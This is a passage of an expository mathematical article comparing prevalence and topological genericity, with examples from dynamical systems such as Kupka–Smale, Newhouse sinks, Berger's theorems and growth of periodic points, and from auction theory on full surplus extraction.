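The map x + x², which has a non-hyperbolic fixed point at 0, shows how the proof works. We add a + bx to it, with a and b random. A fixed point of the new map satisfies x² + bx + a = 0, and the slope there is 1 + b + 2x. The slope is 1 at some fixed point only if a = b²/4, and −1 only if a = b²/4 − 1. So the pairs (a, b) that give a non-hyperbolic fixed point lie on two parabolas, which have area zero, and a random pair lies on neither with probability one.

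The same two numbers suffice for the fixed points of any C¹ map f of the line. For a given b, a non-hyperbolic fixed point x of f(x) + a + bx must satisfy f′(x) = 1 − b or f′(x) = −1 − b. The sets where f′ equals 1 − b are disjoint for different b, so only countably many of them can have positive length. The same is true of −1 − b. For all but countably many b, therefore, the points x that satisfy either equation form a null set. Each such x is a fixed point for only one value of a, namely x − f(x) − bx, and a C¹ function takes null sets to null sets. So for all but countably many b, the values of a that give a non-hyperbolic fixed point have total length zero, which means that the pairs (a, b) that give one have area zero.

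In n dimensions, a fixed point satisfies n equations in n unknowns. A non-hyperbolic fixed point must also satisfy one more condition, that its matrix of derivatives has an eigenvalue of absolute value one. Matrices with such an eigenvalue form a null set, because multiplying a matrix by t > 0 multiplies its eigenvalues by t, so at most n values of t give an eigenvalue of absolute value one. If we can vary the map's values and derivatives independently, then for all but a null set of perturbations, no point satisfies all n + 1 conditions.

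A cycle of period p gives np equations, f(x₁) = x₂, f(x₂) = x₃ and so on back to x₁, in the np coordinates of its points. The extra condition now concerns the product of the p derivative matrices along the cycle, and the scaling argument still works. But the perturbations must be able to produce any values and derivatives at all p points at once. Polynomials of degree up to 2p − 1 can do this. For p = 2 on the line, there are two values and two slopes to set, and a cubic has four coefficients. In more dimensions, the product of the squared distances from x to all the points except xⱼ is a polynomial of degree 2p − 2 that vanishes at those other points, along with its first derivatives. Multiples of it set the value at xⱼ. Multiplying it by a coordinate of x − xⱼ gives a polynomial that adjusts a derivative at xⱼ without changing any of the values.

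A lemma based on Sard's theorem shows that the bad coefficients for this probe form a null set. The set of maps with a non-hyperbolic cycle of period p is therefore shy for each p. Countable unions of shy sets are shy, so the union over all p is also shy, and the proof can treat the periods in any order, unlike the topological proof.

### Maps on curved spaces

The Kupka–Smale theorem concerns maps of compact manifolds, where this definition of prevalence doesn't apply directly. If f is a map of a sphere to itself and g is a small perturbation, f(x) + g(x) will usually lie off the sphere. Hunt and colleagues did not cover this case.

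Kaloshin and Hunt, in *A stretched exponential bound on the rate of growth*, credit Kaloshin with a 1997 proof that the Kupka–Smale theorem also holds on a prevalent set. The result covers both Kupka–Smale conditions. Kaloshin's definition of prevalence develops an idea of Kolmogorov's and uses families of maps instead of shifts. Each family depends smoothly on n parameters. Ott and Yorke call a set P of maps *strictly n-prevalent* if there is an open dense set of such families with two properties:

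- in each of these families, the parameter values whose maps lie outside P form a null set;
- every map is the member at parameter value 0 of at least one of these families.

A countable intersection of strictly n-prevalent sets is called *n-prevalent*. This definition combines the two senses of "most", using topology to select the families and measure to select the members of each family.

Another approach relies on the resemblance between a small neighbourhood in the space of maps and a vector space. On a sphere, we can describe any map close to f by a field of short arrows that show how far and in what direction to move each f(x) along the surface. We can add these arrows as vectors. A set of maps is then shy if, near every map, some such description makes it shy in the original sense. Ott and Yorke report that every n-prevalent set is also prevalent in this sense.

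Kaloshin and Hunt add perturbations in the space around the manifold. For a sphere, they would extend f to a thin shell around it so that the extended map pulls points of the shell strongly towards the sphere. They then add a small perturbation g on the whole shell. The new map no longer maps the sphere to itself, but by a theorem of Neil Fenichel it maps a slightly deformed sphere to itself. Projecting each point of the deformed sphere to the nearest point of the original one gives a map of the original sphere. All the cycles lie on the deformed sphere, and the projection preserves their number and their hyperbolicity. There are many ways to place a manifold in a larger space, and none is privileged, so Kaloshin and Hunt prove their results for all of them.

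### Changes of coordinates

A homeomorphism, a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse, takes open dense sets to open dense sets, so it takes residual sets to residual sets. Prevalence has no such guarantee because it depends on how we add functions. Joly (2008), in *Adaptation of the generic PDE's results to the notion of prevalence*, considers it unclear whether even a diffeomorphism preserves prevalence. In one proof, he changes variables in the domain of a map but not in the target space, because that is where he has to show that a set is prevalent.

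Linear changes of coordinates with a continuous inverse keep shy sets shy, because they turn shifts into shifts. A continuous linear map without an inverse can turn a shy set into one that is not shy. For example, among the sequences whose squares have a finite sum, those that begin with 0 form a shy set, but deleting the first entry turns this set into the whole space.

*Lipschitz images of Haar null sets* (Matoušková, 2000) shows that an invertible non-linear map can turn a set that isn't shy into a shy one. Every separable infinite-dimensional Banach space has a closed set A that contains a shifted copy of every compact subset of the unit ball. A isn't shy, because for any μ with compact support, some piece of the support has positive probability and is small enough to fit in the unit ball after a shift, so some shifted copy of A contains it. A one-to-one map of the space onto itself,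 which changes all distances by at most a fixed factor in either direction, turns A into a set that meets every line in length zero. The new set is shy, because the uniform distribution on any line segment can serve as μ.

In finite dimensions this can't happen, because a map with that property multiplies volumes by at most a fixed factor and so preserves null sets. In infinite dimensions, two researchers who describe the same systems in different non-linear coordinates could disagree about what holds for almost every system. Matoušková's example doesn't settle whether they could still disagree if the coordinates were smooth, since her map need not be smooth.

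### Proportions of a function space

Prevalence covers only sets whose exceptions are negligible. Hunt and colleagues also propose a measure for intermediate cases. For a set S and a perturbation distribution μ, they consider the lowest and highest probabilities that μ gives to shifted copies of S. The *lower density* of S is the largest value that the lowest probability can reach or approach as μ varies, and the *upper density* is the smallest value that the highest probability can reach or approach. If the two densities are equal, their common value is the *relative prevalence* of S.

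The set of functions whose integral has a fractional part below 0.7 has relative prevalence 0.7, because every shifted copy of it has probability 0.7 when μ is the uniform distribution on the constant functions with values from 0 to 1. But the set of functions with a positive integral has no relative prevalence. Shifting this set by a large enough constant makes its probability 0 or 1, depending on the direction, under any μ with compact support, so its lower density is 0 and its upper density is 1. In an ordinary sense half of all functions have a positive integral, since changing the sign of f swaps the positive and negative cases, but shifts don't preserve this symmetry.

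Relative prevalence zero is also weaker than shyness. A ball, for example, has relative prevalence zero but isn't shy. Every bounded set has relative prevalence zero, because we can spread μ along a segment so long that the set contains only a small fraction of μ.

### The gap between prevalence and probability

Unlike a null set in finite dimensions, a shy set in infinite dimensions can have probability one under the distribution that generates the functions, however smoothly that distribution is spread out. Stinchcombe (2001), in *The gap between probability and prevalence*, showed that for every probability measure, some shy set has probability one.

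The reason is that in infinite dimensions all compact sets are shy. Let K be a compact set, and consider all the multiples α(x − y) of differences between two of its points. With α between −N and N these multiples form another compact set, and a compact set contains no ball in infinite dimensions, so it is nowhere dense. Taking every whole number N gives a countable union of nowhere dense sets, which by Baire's theorem can't be the whole space. Some direction v is therefore not a multiple of any difference between points of K. Every line in the direction v meets K at most once, so the multiples of v form a probe. (Hunt and colleagues point out that this proof about prevalence uses a residual set.)

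For any probability measure on a complete separable space and each n, a standard theorem gives a compact set Kₙ with probability at least 1 − 1/n. The union of the Kₙ has probability one, and it is shy because it is a countable union of shy sets.

For example, suppose we draw a random sequence by choosing each aₙ independently and uniformly between −2⁻ⁿ and 2⁻ⁿ. The absolute values of its terms add up to at most 1, so the series a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … always converges. But the series diverges for almost every sequence whose squares have a finite sum, in the sense of prevalence, so this sampling procedure never produces the typical behaviour.

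Stinchcombe also considers repeated independent draws. Suppose points are drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, and the nth draw counts as a visit to x if it lands within 1/n of x. The chance that the nth draw visits x is about 2/n, and these chances add up to infinity, so almost every x receives infinitely many visits. In the usual infinite-dimensional spaces, by contrast, only a shy set of points receives infinitely many visits, however slowly the permitted distance shrinks to zero.

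This doesn't contradict any prevalence theorem. The definition requires perturbations with compact support, so all the perturbed versions of a single f lie in a shy set. The theorem holds because the same distribution of perturbations works for every f. So suitable random noise, however small, destroys a non-hyperbolic cycle with probability one. If some other process generates the maps, we have to check separately whether it produces non-hyperbolic cycles.

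## When do residual sets and prevalence disagree?

The Kupka–Smale theorem is true in either sense of "most", because its conditions hold for both a residual set and a prevalent set of maps. Other properties are typical in one sense and exceptional in the other. Hunt and colleagues listed several examples from earlier research. In the simplest examples, only one number varies, so a property is prevalent exactly when its exceptions have total length zero.

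### Numbers close to fractions

Fractions approximate some irrational numbers much better than others. A *Liouville number* is an irrational number x such that for every n, some fraction p/q with q ≥ 2 satisfies |x − p/q| < 1/qⁿ. One example is 0.110001…, which has a 1 in the decimal places numbered by the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, and 0 everywhere else. Cutting it off after the third 1 gives a fraction with denominator q = 10⁶ and an error of about 10⁻²⁴, or 1/q⁴. Cutting it off after later 1s gives errors of about 1/q⁵, 1/q⁶ and so on, where q is the new denominator each time.

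The Liouville numbers form a residual set. For a given n, the numbers within 1/qⁿ of some fraction p/q form a union of open intervals, which is dense because it contains every fraction. The Liouville numbers are the intersection of these open dense sets over all n.

They also form a null set. Between 0 and 1 there are q + 1 fractions with denominator q, and the intervals around them have total length at most 2(q + 1)/qⁿ. Adding this up over all q ≥ 2 gives about 0.006 for n = 10, and the sum tends to zero as n grows.

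*Diophantine numbers* stay farther from fractions than Liouville numbers do. A number x is Diophantine if, for every exponent s > 2, there is a c > 0 such that |x − p/q| > c/qˢ for every fraction p/q. Almost every number is Diophantine because, for each s, the intervals of radius c/qˢ around all the fractions between 0 and 1 have a finite total length proportional to c. The numbers that violate the condition for every c therefore fit inside sets of arbitrarily small length. But a generic number is Liouville, and no Liouville number is Diophantine, so the Diophantine numbers are meagre even though a number chosen at random is Diophantine with probability one.

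### Disturbed rotations

The distinction matters in dynamics because a rotation by a fraction α of a full turn almost returns to its starting position after q steps if α is very close to p/q. Vladimir Arnold studied what happens to rotations of a circle under a small disturbance, using the maps

f(x) = x + ω + ε sin x (mod 2π),

with ε between 0 and 1. A fixed point exists if ω + ε sin x = 0 for some x, which is possible whenever ω is within ε of 0. Inside this window there are two fixed points, and one of them attracts nearby states because the slope there, 1 + ε cos x, is less than 1. Near ω = π there is a window about ε²/2 wide in which the map has an attracting cycle of period 2. Every fraction p/q has a window of its own, in which the trajectories advance by p/q of a turn per step on average.

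For any ε strictly between 0 and 1, these windows together form an open dense set, so having a stable cycle is generic. But as Hunt and colleagues note, the total length of the windows tends to zero as ε does. With ε = 0.1, the window around 0 is 0.2 wide and the one around π about 0.005, while ω ranges over an interval of length 2π, or about 6.28. For small ε, a random ω will therefore probably give a map with no stable cycle, although an arbitrarily small change to ω can produce one. The disagreement is only one of degree, since the windows have positive total length for each fixed ε.

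It becomes complete for maps of the complex plane of the form

z ↦ λz + z²f(z), with λ = e^(2πiα).

Close to 0, such a map is nearly a rotation by a fraction α of a turn. Carl Ludwig Siegel proved that for every α that is not a Liouville number, and so for almost every α, an analytic change of coordinates turns the map into an exact rotation near 0. Hubert Cremer had already proved that if f is a non-zero polynomial, then for a residual set of α no such change of coordinates exists.

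We can find the change of coordinates by writing it as a power series and solving for its coefficients one by one. The coefficient of zⁿ involves dividing by λⁿ − λ, which is close to zero when (n − 1)α is close to a whole number. If α is not a Liouville number, these divisors shrink no faster than some power of 1/n, and Siegel showed that the series still converges.

The map λz + z² illustrates the opposite result. Applying it m times gives a polynomial of degree 2ᵐ with leading coefficient 1, which has 2ᵐ − 1 fixed points besides 0 (counted with multiplicity). The product of their absolute values is |λᵐ − 1|, so at least one of them has absolute value at most |λᵐ − 1|^(1/(2ᵐ − 1)). If α is extraordinarily close to fractions p/m for infinitely many m, this bound gets arbitrarily small, so there are cycles arbitrarily close to 0. An irrational rotation has no cycles apart from its centre,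 so no change of coordinates can turn the map into a rotation. The values of α that are this close to fractions form a residual set, by the same argument as for the Liouville numbers.

### Typical trajectories and typical curves

"Most" can also refer to the starting states of a single system. Michał Misiurewicz proved that, under the map z ↦ eᶻ on the complex plane, for any two open regions some trajectory starts in one and enters the other. The starting points whose trajectories enter a given disc therefore form an open dense set. Intersecting these sets over a suitable countable collection of discs shows that a generic starting point has a trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the plane.

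Mikhail Lyubich and Mary Rees showed that almost every trajectory instead keeps returning arbitrarily close only to the points on the trajectory of 0, which begins 0, 1, 2.72, 15.15 and then jumps to about 3.8 million. Roughly speaking, a point with a large real part x moves to a circle of radius eˣ, and nearly half of that circle has a hugely negative real part. From there, the next step lands extremely close to 0, and the point then follows the trajectory of 0 until its real part is large again.

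Curves give a disagreement in a function space, where the exceptions are shy. Joly cites a theorem that for almost every continuous curve in the plane, the image is the closure of its interior, so the curve fills a solid region. The image of a generic curve has no interior at all. To see this, fix a disc and consider the curves that miss at least one of its points. These curves form an open set because a curve that misses a point also misses a small area around it. They are dense because paths made of finitely many straight segments approximate every curve. Taking countably many discs gives the result. (The path of a particle in Brownian motion in the plane has area zero with probability one, so these paths belong to a shy set.)

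### Infinitely many sinks

In 1965 Smale conjectured that a generic diffeomorphism satisfies *Axiom A*, a form of hyperbolicity that implies finitely many attractors. Berger (2016) recounts in *Emergence and non-typicality of the finiteness of the attractors in many topologies* that Smale and Ralph Abraham soon found a counterexample, and that Newhouse found a much more extreme one in 1974. For every r ≥ 2 and every compact manifold of dimension at least 2, there is a non-empty open set of Cʳ diffeomorphisms in which a generic member has infinitely many *sinks*, or attracting cycles.

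The construction starts from a *homoclinic tangency*, a point where the stable and unstable manifolds of the same saddle are tangent. Suppose the map shrinks areas near the saddle. A state close to the tangency can pass near the saddle, stay there for many steps and then come back. Kaloshin describes how a small change to the map makes this return, suitably magnified, as close as we like to

(x, y) ↦ (y, y² + c)

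for any c between −2 and ¼. With c = 0 the origin is an attracting fixed point, so the original map has acquired a sink.

A small change to the map can also remove a single tangency. Newhouse therefore used a hyperbolic set containing infinitely many saddles. Its stable and unstable manifolds cross a suitable curve in two Cantor sets, and every point the two sets share is a tangency. He defined the *thickness* of such a set by comparing its pieces with the gaps next to them. If both sets are thick enough and neither lies in a gap of the other, they intersect, even after a small change to the map. This gives an open set of maps, now called a *Newhouse domain*, in which maps with homoclinic tangencies are dense.

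So an arbitrarily small change to any map in such a domain can add a sink, and the sink survives further small changes because it is hyperbolic. If we start with an area-shrinking saddle, the maps with at least N sinks form an open dense set for each N. The maps in all of these sets have infinitely many sinks.

This argument doesn't tell us how likely such a map is. Suppose that varying one parameter moves a map through a homoclinic tangency. Newhouse and Robinson proved that some interval of parameters near the tangency has a dense subset for which infinitely many sinks coexist, as described in *Simultaneous Continuation of Infinitely Many Sinks Near a Quadratic Homoclinic Tangency* (2008). *How often do simple dynamical processes have infinitely many coexisting sinks?* (Tedeschini-Lalli and Yorke, 1986) studies the probability of choosing such a parameter. Hunt and colleagues report that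 the parameter set Newhouse and Robinson constructed is residual in an interval but has measure zero.

A set of this kind can have measure zero for the same reason as the residual set built from the intervals Uₙ in the first section. Each sink exists only for a short range of parameters, and the lengths of these ranges can have a finite sum. But the measure-zero result covers only the constructed set, so other parameters could still have infinitely many sinks.

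### Kolmogorov's proposal and Berger's theorem

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1954, Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to bring probability into the question. The space of maps has no volume, but a family of maps with finitely many parameters does have one. He considered deformations of the form

f_a(x) = f₀(x) + aφ(x, a)

and asked whether a behaviour of f₀ persists for small a. If it does so in even one example, he argued, we should regard the behaviour as "important and not negligible".

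His student Arnold turned the idea into a definition. A property is typical in this sense if, for a generic family of maps with k parameters, almost every parameter value gives a map with the property. With k = 0, each family is a single map, so the definition reduces to genericity. Unlike prevalence, Arnold's definition doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates. However, Berger mentions in his survey that some artificial sets are typical for families with k parameters but have measure zero within every family with k + 1.

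Charles Pugh and Michael Shub conjectured that a typical diffeomorphism in this sense has only finitely many attractors, and Palis made similar conjectures for one-dimensional maps and for diffeomorphisms of surfaces. If these conjectures were true, Newhouse's maps would resemble the Liouville numbers, generic but almost never found by choosing a parameter at random.

In *Generic family with robustly infinitely many sinks* (2014), Berger refuted the Pugh–Shub conjecture. The paper proves that some non-empty open set of families of diffeomorphisms has a residual subset in which every family has infinitely many sinks at every parameter value of size at most 1. This holds for any number of parameters, any finite number of derivatives r ≥ 2 and any compact manifold of dimension at least 3. It also holds on surfaces if the maps need not be invertible. Berger's 2016 paper extended the theorem to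 r = 1.

In an ordinary family, curves that are tangent at parameter a₀ move relative to each other at a steady rate as a moves away from a₀, which breaks the tangency. To keep them tangent over a window of width α, we would have to cancel a displacement of about α within that window. This would change the family's derivative with respect to a by about 1, which isn't a small change. Berger therefore uses tangencies for which the displacement is only of order (a − a₀)ᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of derivatives with respect to a that count in measuring closeness. Cancelling it over the window changes the dth derivative by only about αᵈ⁺¹/αᵈ = α. With d = 2 and α = 0.01, for example, moving the curves by about 0.000001 changes the second derivative by about 0.01. A further small change then produces a sink that exists throughout the window.

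Such slow tangencies must exist near every parameter and survive changes to the family. To achieve this, Berger adapted a type of hyperbolic set called a *blender*, which Christian Bonatti and Lorenzo Díaz had introduced. A simple model uses the maps 2x/3 + ⅓ and 2x/3 − ⅓. They send the interval from −1 to 1 onto two shorter intervals that overlap, so repeating them never opens a gap, even if we change the maps slightly. (The maps x/3 + ⅔ and x/3 − ⅔ do leave a gap, and repeating them produces a Cantor set.) Because there are no gaps, any curve of a suitable kind is tangent to one of the blender's unstable manifolds. In Berger's version, the *parablender*, one of these manifolds also moves with the curve as a varies, matching the curve's first d derivatives with respect to a.

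With one parameter, the windows of radius α around the multiples of 4α cover only half the line. A second copy of the construction, in another part of the state space, has its windows shifted by 2α and covers the other half, so every parameter has a new sink. Berger repeated this with smaller and smaller α to obtain, for each N, an open dense set of families with at least N sinks at every parameter. The intersection of these sets over all N is residual, and it is dense by Baire's theorem. Every family in it has infinitely many sinks at every parameter.

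In Berger's open set, generic families have infinitely many sinks at every parameter, so measuring parameters doesn't restore finiteness. The theorem still doesn't show that infinitely many sinks are typical because, as Berger pointed out, other families might pass through the same maps and have finitely many sinks at almost every parameter.

Berger, Crovisier and Pujals (2021), in *Germ-typicality of the coexistence of infinitely many sinks*, came closer to ruling this out. For surface maps that are smoothly invertible near each point, with 2 ≤ r < ∞, they found open sets of maps in which every generic one-parameter family has infinitely many sinks for all sufficiently small a, with a threshold that depends on the family. A generic family in such an open set therefore has infinitely many sinks on an open dense set of parameters, but this set need not have full measure. In 2021 it was still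 unknown whether infinitely many sinks are typical in Arnold's sense anywhere in the space of maps. The corresponding question for prevalence, which Gorodetski and Kaloshin had studied, was also unresolved.

Berger's families can also have more complicated attractors. *Berger domains and Kolmogorov typicality of infinitely many invariant circles* (2021) constructs generic families with infinitely many attracting circles at every parameter. In *Typical coexistence of infinitely many strange attractors* (2021), generic families have infinitely many strange attractors at almost every parameter. These attractors are neither cycles nor smooth curves.

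### How fast the number of cycles grows

For sinks, the prevalence question remained open. For the number of periodic points, theorems exist on both sides, and they conflict outright.

Let Pₙ(f) be the number of isolated states that return to themselves after n steps of a map f. Doubling the angle on a circle, for example, gives Pₙ = 2ⁿ − 1. In 1965 Michael Artin and Barry Mazur proved that maps with at most exponential growth, Pₙ(f) ≤ exp(Cn) for some C, are dense. Later questions from Smale and Rufus Bowen led to the problem of whether such maps are generic.

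Kaloshin showed that maps whose number of periodic points grows at most exponentially with the period are not generic in a Newhouse domain. Let 2 ≤ r < ∞, and let Pₙ(f) be the number of periodic points of period n of a Cʳ diffeomorphism f. For any sequence of positive integers a₁, a₂, a₃, …, however fast it grows, a generic f in any Newhouse domain has an unbounded ratio Pₙ(f)/aₙ. It therefore has more than aₙ periodic points of period n for infinitely many n, even if aₙ is roughly exp(exp(n)). The residual set of maps with this property depends on the chosen sequence.

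The proof uses a theorem of Gonchenko, Shilnikov and Turaev, by which maps with extremely flat periodic points are dense in a Newhouse domain. Along one direction at such a point, the return map has the form

x ↦ x + bxᵏ⁺¹ + smaller terms,

with k as large as we like. If k ≥ r, we can remove everything after the first x on an interval of length s, and this changes the rth derivative by only about sᵏ⁺¹⁻ʳ, which tends to zero with s. Every state on that short piece of curve now returns to itself. Another tiny change breaks the piece up into as many hyperbolic periodic points as we want, and these survive small further changes. Repeating this for longer and longer periods gives the countable list of open dense conditions that the theorem needs.

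By contrast, Kaloshin and Hunt proved that for 1 < r ≤ ∞, a prevalent diffeomorphism satisfies

Pₙ(f) ≤ exp(Cn¹⁺ᵟ) for all n,

for every δ > 0, with a constant C that depends on f and δ. This is only slightly weaker than an exponential bound. Now let aₙ be exp(n²), rounded up to a whole number, and take δ = ½. For a prevalent map the ratio Pₙ(f)/aₙ is at most exp(Cn¹·⁵ − n²), which tends to zero, but for a generic map in a Newhouse domain it is unbounded. The maps for which it is unbounded are therefore residual in the domain and also shy.

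The proof of the bound depends on how close the cycles come to being non-hyperbolic. Let γₙ(f) be the smallest margin by which any state of period n avoids having an eigenvalue of absolute value one. (The exact definition also accounts for how the matrix of derivatives acts on vectors.) If f has two continuous derivatives, each of these states has a neighbourhood of radius about M⁻²ⁿγₙ(f) that contains no other state of the same period, where M depends on the size of the derivatives. Only a limited number of such neighbourhoods fit in a compact manifold, so a lower bound on γₙ gives an upper bound on Pₙ. Kaloshin and Hunt showed that a random perturbation makes γₙ at least exp(−Cn¹⁺ᵟ) with probability one. Their perturbations are power series with random coefficients, and the method needs infinitely many coefficients. For example, the terms of degree k can be as large as τ/k!, where τ is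 a small constant.

Arnold had asked for a proof that growth is at most exponential "with probability one", meaning at almost every parameter of a generic family. Kaloshin and Hunt also gave a version of their bound for almost every parameter of a generic family. Yet Berger (2017), in *Generic family displaying robustly a fast growth*, proved what looks like the opposite. For any finite r ≥ 1 and any number of parameters, on every compact manifold of dimension at least 2, there is a non-empty open set of families in which a generic family outgrows any prescribed sequence at every parameter value. (In dimension 2 his maps need not have inverses.)

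The results are compatible because they use "generic" differently. Berger selects the families by a residual set, as Arnold intended, whereas Kaloshin and Hunt select them by a condition based on measure. Kaloshin and Hunt had considered what share of the parameters in a topologically generic family gives faster than exponential growth, and called this "so far an unreachable question". In Berger's open set of families, the share is 100 per cent. He did not settle the case of infinitely differentiable families but conjectured that fast growth occurs there too.

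A theorem of Dmitry Turaev helps explain why generic maps can behave so wildly. For every r ≥ 2, he found an open set of surface diffeomorphisms in which a dense subset of the maps have some iterate that fixes every state in a region. A small change within that region can then create many kinds of behaviour, including any number of cycles. A property is generic in Turaev's open set if it follows from countably many conditions, each of which such a change can produce in a way that survives further small changes. Berger conjectured in his survey that, in sufficiently high dimension, every such property is also typical in Kolmogorov's sense somewhere in the space of diffeomorphisms.

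### Where the two notions agree

In most of these disagreements, a generic case satisfies infinitely many conditions. An arbitrarily small change is enough to satisfy any one of them, but a random choice is unlikely to satisfy infinitely many. The two notions tend to agree when the exceptions have to satisfy an extra equation, as non-hyperbolic fixed points do, because such exceptions are negligible in both senses.

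In 2008, Joly reported that, to his knowledge, every property that mathematicians had proved generic for partial differential equations was also prevalent. He was relieved that applications wouldn't depend on "a moral and arbitrary choice" between the two notions. For example, the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in a bounded two- or three-dimensional region have only finitely many steady solutions for most combinations of applied force and boundary velocity, in both senses of "most".

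Many of the proofs use Smale's extension of Sard's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. It applies to equations whose linear approximations are invertible except in finitely many dimensions. Near any solution, we can solve the invertible part directly, which leaves finitely many equations in finitely many unknowns. By Sard's theorem, the degenerate values of this system form a null set, so perturbations in these finitely many dimensions avoid degeneracy with probability one, which proves prevalence. The non-degenerate values also form an open set locally, and it is dense because prevalent sets are dense. Countably many local pieces cover the whole problem, so the same argument also proves genericity.

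The two notions also agree about the long-run behaviour of *strongly monotone* systems, which preserve an ordering of their states. In heat flow, for example, if one temperature profile starts at least as high as another everywhere and higher somewhere, it is higher everywhere at any later time. Earlier work on discrete-time systems of this kind showed that, under suitable smoothness and compactness conditions, the trajectory of a generic starting state converges to a cycle that is linearly stable, meaning that no eigenvalue has absolute value greater than one. In *Prevalent Behavior of Smooth Strongly Monotone Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Yao and Zhang (2021) proved that this also holds for a prevalent set of starting states.

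Their proof uses a line of states, each strictly above the ones before it. A state is exceptional if its trajectory doesn't converge to a linearly stable cycle. Each exceptional state on the line has an interval of states just above it that share the same long-run behaviour, and none of them is exceptional. The intervals for different exceptional states don't overlap, and a line can contain only countably many such intervals, so it contains only countably many exceptional states. A random state on the line is therefore exceptional with probability zero, so a segment of the line can serve as the perturbation.

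Even in these systems, the agreement depends on the property. Wang and colleagues cite an example by Janusz Mierczyński in which a smaller set of starting states, defined by more specific conditions on their trajectories, is open and dense but not prevalent. These states all converge to linearly stable cycles, but a prevalence theorem also has to include convergent states that don't meet his conditions.

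## How have other fields chosen between the two?

Economists and philosophers also have theorems whose conclusions depend on what "most" means. The economists disagree about auctions, and the philosophers disagree about whether someone who learns from evidence should be certain of reaching the truth.

### Selling to buyers with private information

A seller offers one item to two buyers. Each buyer knows whether the item is worth 15 euros or 6 euros to her, but the seller doesn't. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so each buyer does best by bidding her true value. If one buyer values the item at 15 euros and the other at 6, the first buyer wins, pays 6 euros and keeps a surplus of 9. Economists call this surplus an *information rent*, because she gets it as a result of the seller not knowing her value.

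Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that the seller can often recover the rent with a side bet. Suppose a buyer with value 15 thinks there is a ⅔ probability that the other buyer's value is also 15, while a buyer with value 6 puts that probability at ⅓. Everyone who takes part must pay the seller 6 euros if the other buyer bids 15, but receives 3 euros if the other bids 6. A low-value buyer expects to break even on the bet, since ⅓ × 6 = ⅔ × 3. A high-value buyer expects to lose ⅔ × 6 − ⅓ × 3 = 3 euros, which equals the rent she expects from the auction (⅓ × 9). Her own bid doesn't affect the bet, so she still bids truthfully. The seller now collects 12 euros on average, which is the item's average value to whoever values it most.

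Any correlation between the values is enough, but weak correlation requires large bets. If the two probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, a buyer would have to pay about 112 euros whenever the other bid 15. The theorem therefore assumes that buyers don't mind risk and can cover any loss.

Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017) explain in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction* that, with more than two possible values, the seller can extract everything if no buyer's beliefs at one type are a weighted average of her beliefs at other types. When the number of types is fixed and finite, and the other buyers have enough of them, this condition fails only by exact coincidence. Full extraction is then typical in both senses, so private information usually earns its holder nothing. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny wrote that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm",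 the standard theory of how to design auctions and similar institutions.

### Why the priors that allow extraction are shy

Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, rejected the assumption that the number of types is fixed. A buyer's type consists of her value and her beliefs about the other buyers' types, and nothing limits how many types a realistic model needs. They asked which *priors* allow full extraction. A prior is a probability distribution over all combinations of types, and every buyer derives her beliefs from it.

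Full extraction requires that a buyer's beliefs reveal her value, a property known as "beliefs determine preferences". If two types of buyer have the same beliefs but values of 15 and 6, every bet is worth the same to both. The high-value type can then imitate the low-value type and keep the difference of 9 whenever she wins.

A mixture that puts 99 per cent of its weight on a prior with this property and 1 per cent on a prior without it still contains types with the same beliefs and different values, so it lacks the property. Heifetz and Neeman argue that a seller who could hold either of two priors could also be unsure which is right, so the family of priors should be *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Priors with a fixed number of types don't form a convex family, because mixing two priors with two types per buyer can give a prior with four types per buyer.

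To show that the exceptions are shy, they needed a version of prevalence for convex sets. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if we add a multiple of some distribution to a prior, the result is no longer a prior unless the multiple is zero. The set of all priors is therefore shy in the vector space around it, and a theorem about almost every point of that space could be false for every prior. Anderson and Zame (2001), in *Genericity with Infinitely Many Parameters*, dealt with this problem by defining shyness relative to a convex set C. In the simpler of their two definitions, a subset E is *finitely shy* in C if there is a finite-dimensional space of perturbations with two properties:

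- some shifted copy of C meets it in a set of positive volume;
- every shifted copy of E meets it in a set of volume zero.

A countable union of finitely shy sets need not be finitely shy, so they also gave a broader and more complicated definition that allows countable unions. Among other applications, they proved that certain financial models typically have an equilibrium. They considered topological notions "less compelling" and thought that economists had used them because they lacked a counterpart to volume.

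The priors whose beliefs determine preferences form a *face* of the convex family. An edge of a triangle is a face, because a mixture of two points of the triangle lies on the edge only if both points do. Let f be a prior on the face and g one outside it, and perturb in the direction g − f. If a line in this direction met the face at two points f₁ and f₂, we could label them so that f₁ = f₂ + t(g − f) for some t > 0, and then

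(f₁ + tf)/(1 + t) = (f₂ + tg)/(1 + t).

The left side lies on the face because it is a mixture of points on the face, while the right side lies off it because it contains a positive share of g. Every such line therefore meets the face at most once, and a random perturbation along it misses the face with probability one. Apart from some technical conditions, the argument needs only one prior outside the face. The priors that allow full extraction all lie on the face, so they are shy too.

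### Why they are also residual

Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, reached the opposite conclusion. They considered priors on the *universal type space*, which contains every possible combination of values, beliefs about values, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Heifetz and Neeman's theorem also covers this space. Chen and Xiong used the *weak topology*, in which a small change to a prior can move all its probability to slightly different types, or a little of it to very different ones.

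Gizatulina and Hellwig outline the proof. Priors with finitely many types are dense in this topology, and Crémer and McLean's theorem applies to them, so priors that allow full extraction lie arbitrarily close to every prior. The seller can extend the payment rule for one of these priors continuously to all types, then reduce every payment slightly so that buyers strictly gain by taking part. The rule still works for all nearby priors, except perhaps for some improbable types, whom the seller can exclude at little cost. So for every ε > 0, the priors that let the seller collect all but ε of the expected surplus contain an open dense set. Intersecting these open dense sets for ε = 1, ½, ⅓ and so on gives a residual set.

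The two results are compatible. If the two priors in the 99-to-1 mixture above have no types in common, the seller can still extract everything in 99 per cent of cases, so the contamination rules out full extraction but costs the seller very little. Heifetz and Neeman conjectured that for small ε, neither the set of priors that allow the seller to collect at least a share 1 − ε of the surplus nor its complement is shy. If they are right, prevalence does not settle whether a seller can typically collect 99 per cent of the surplus.

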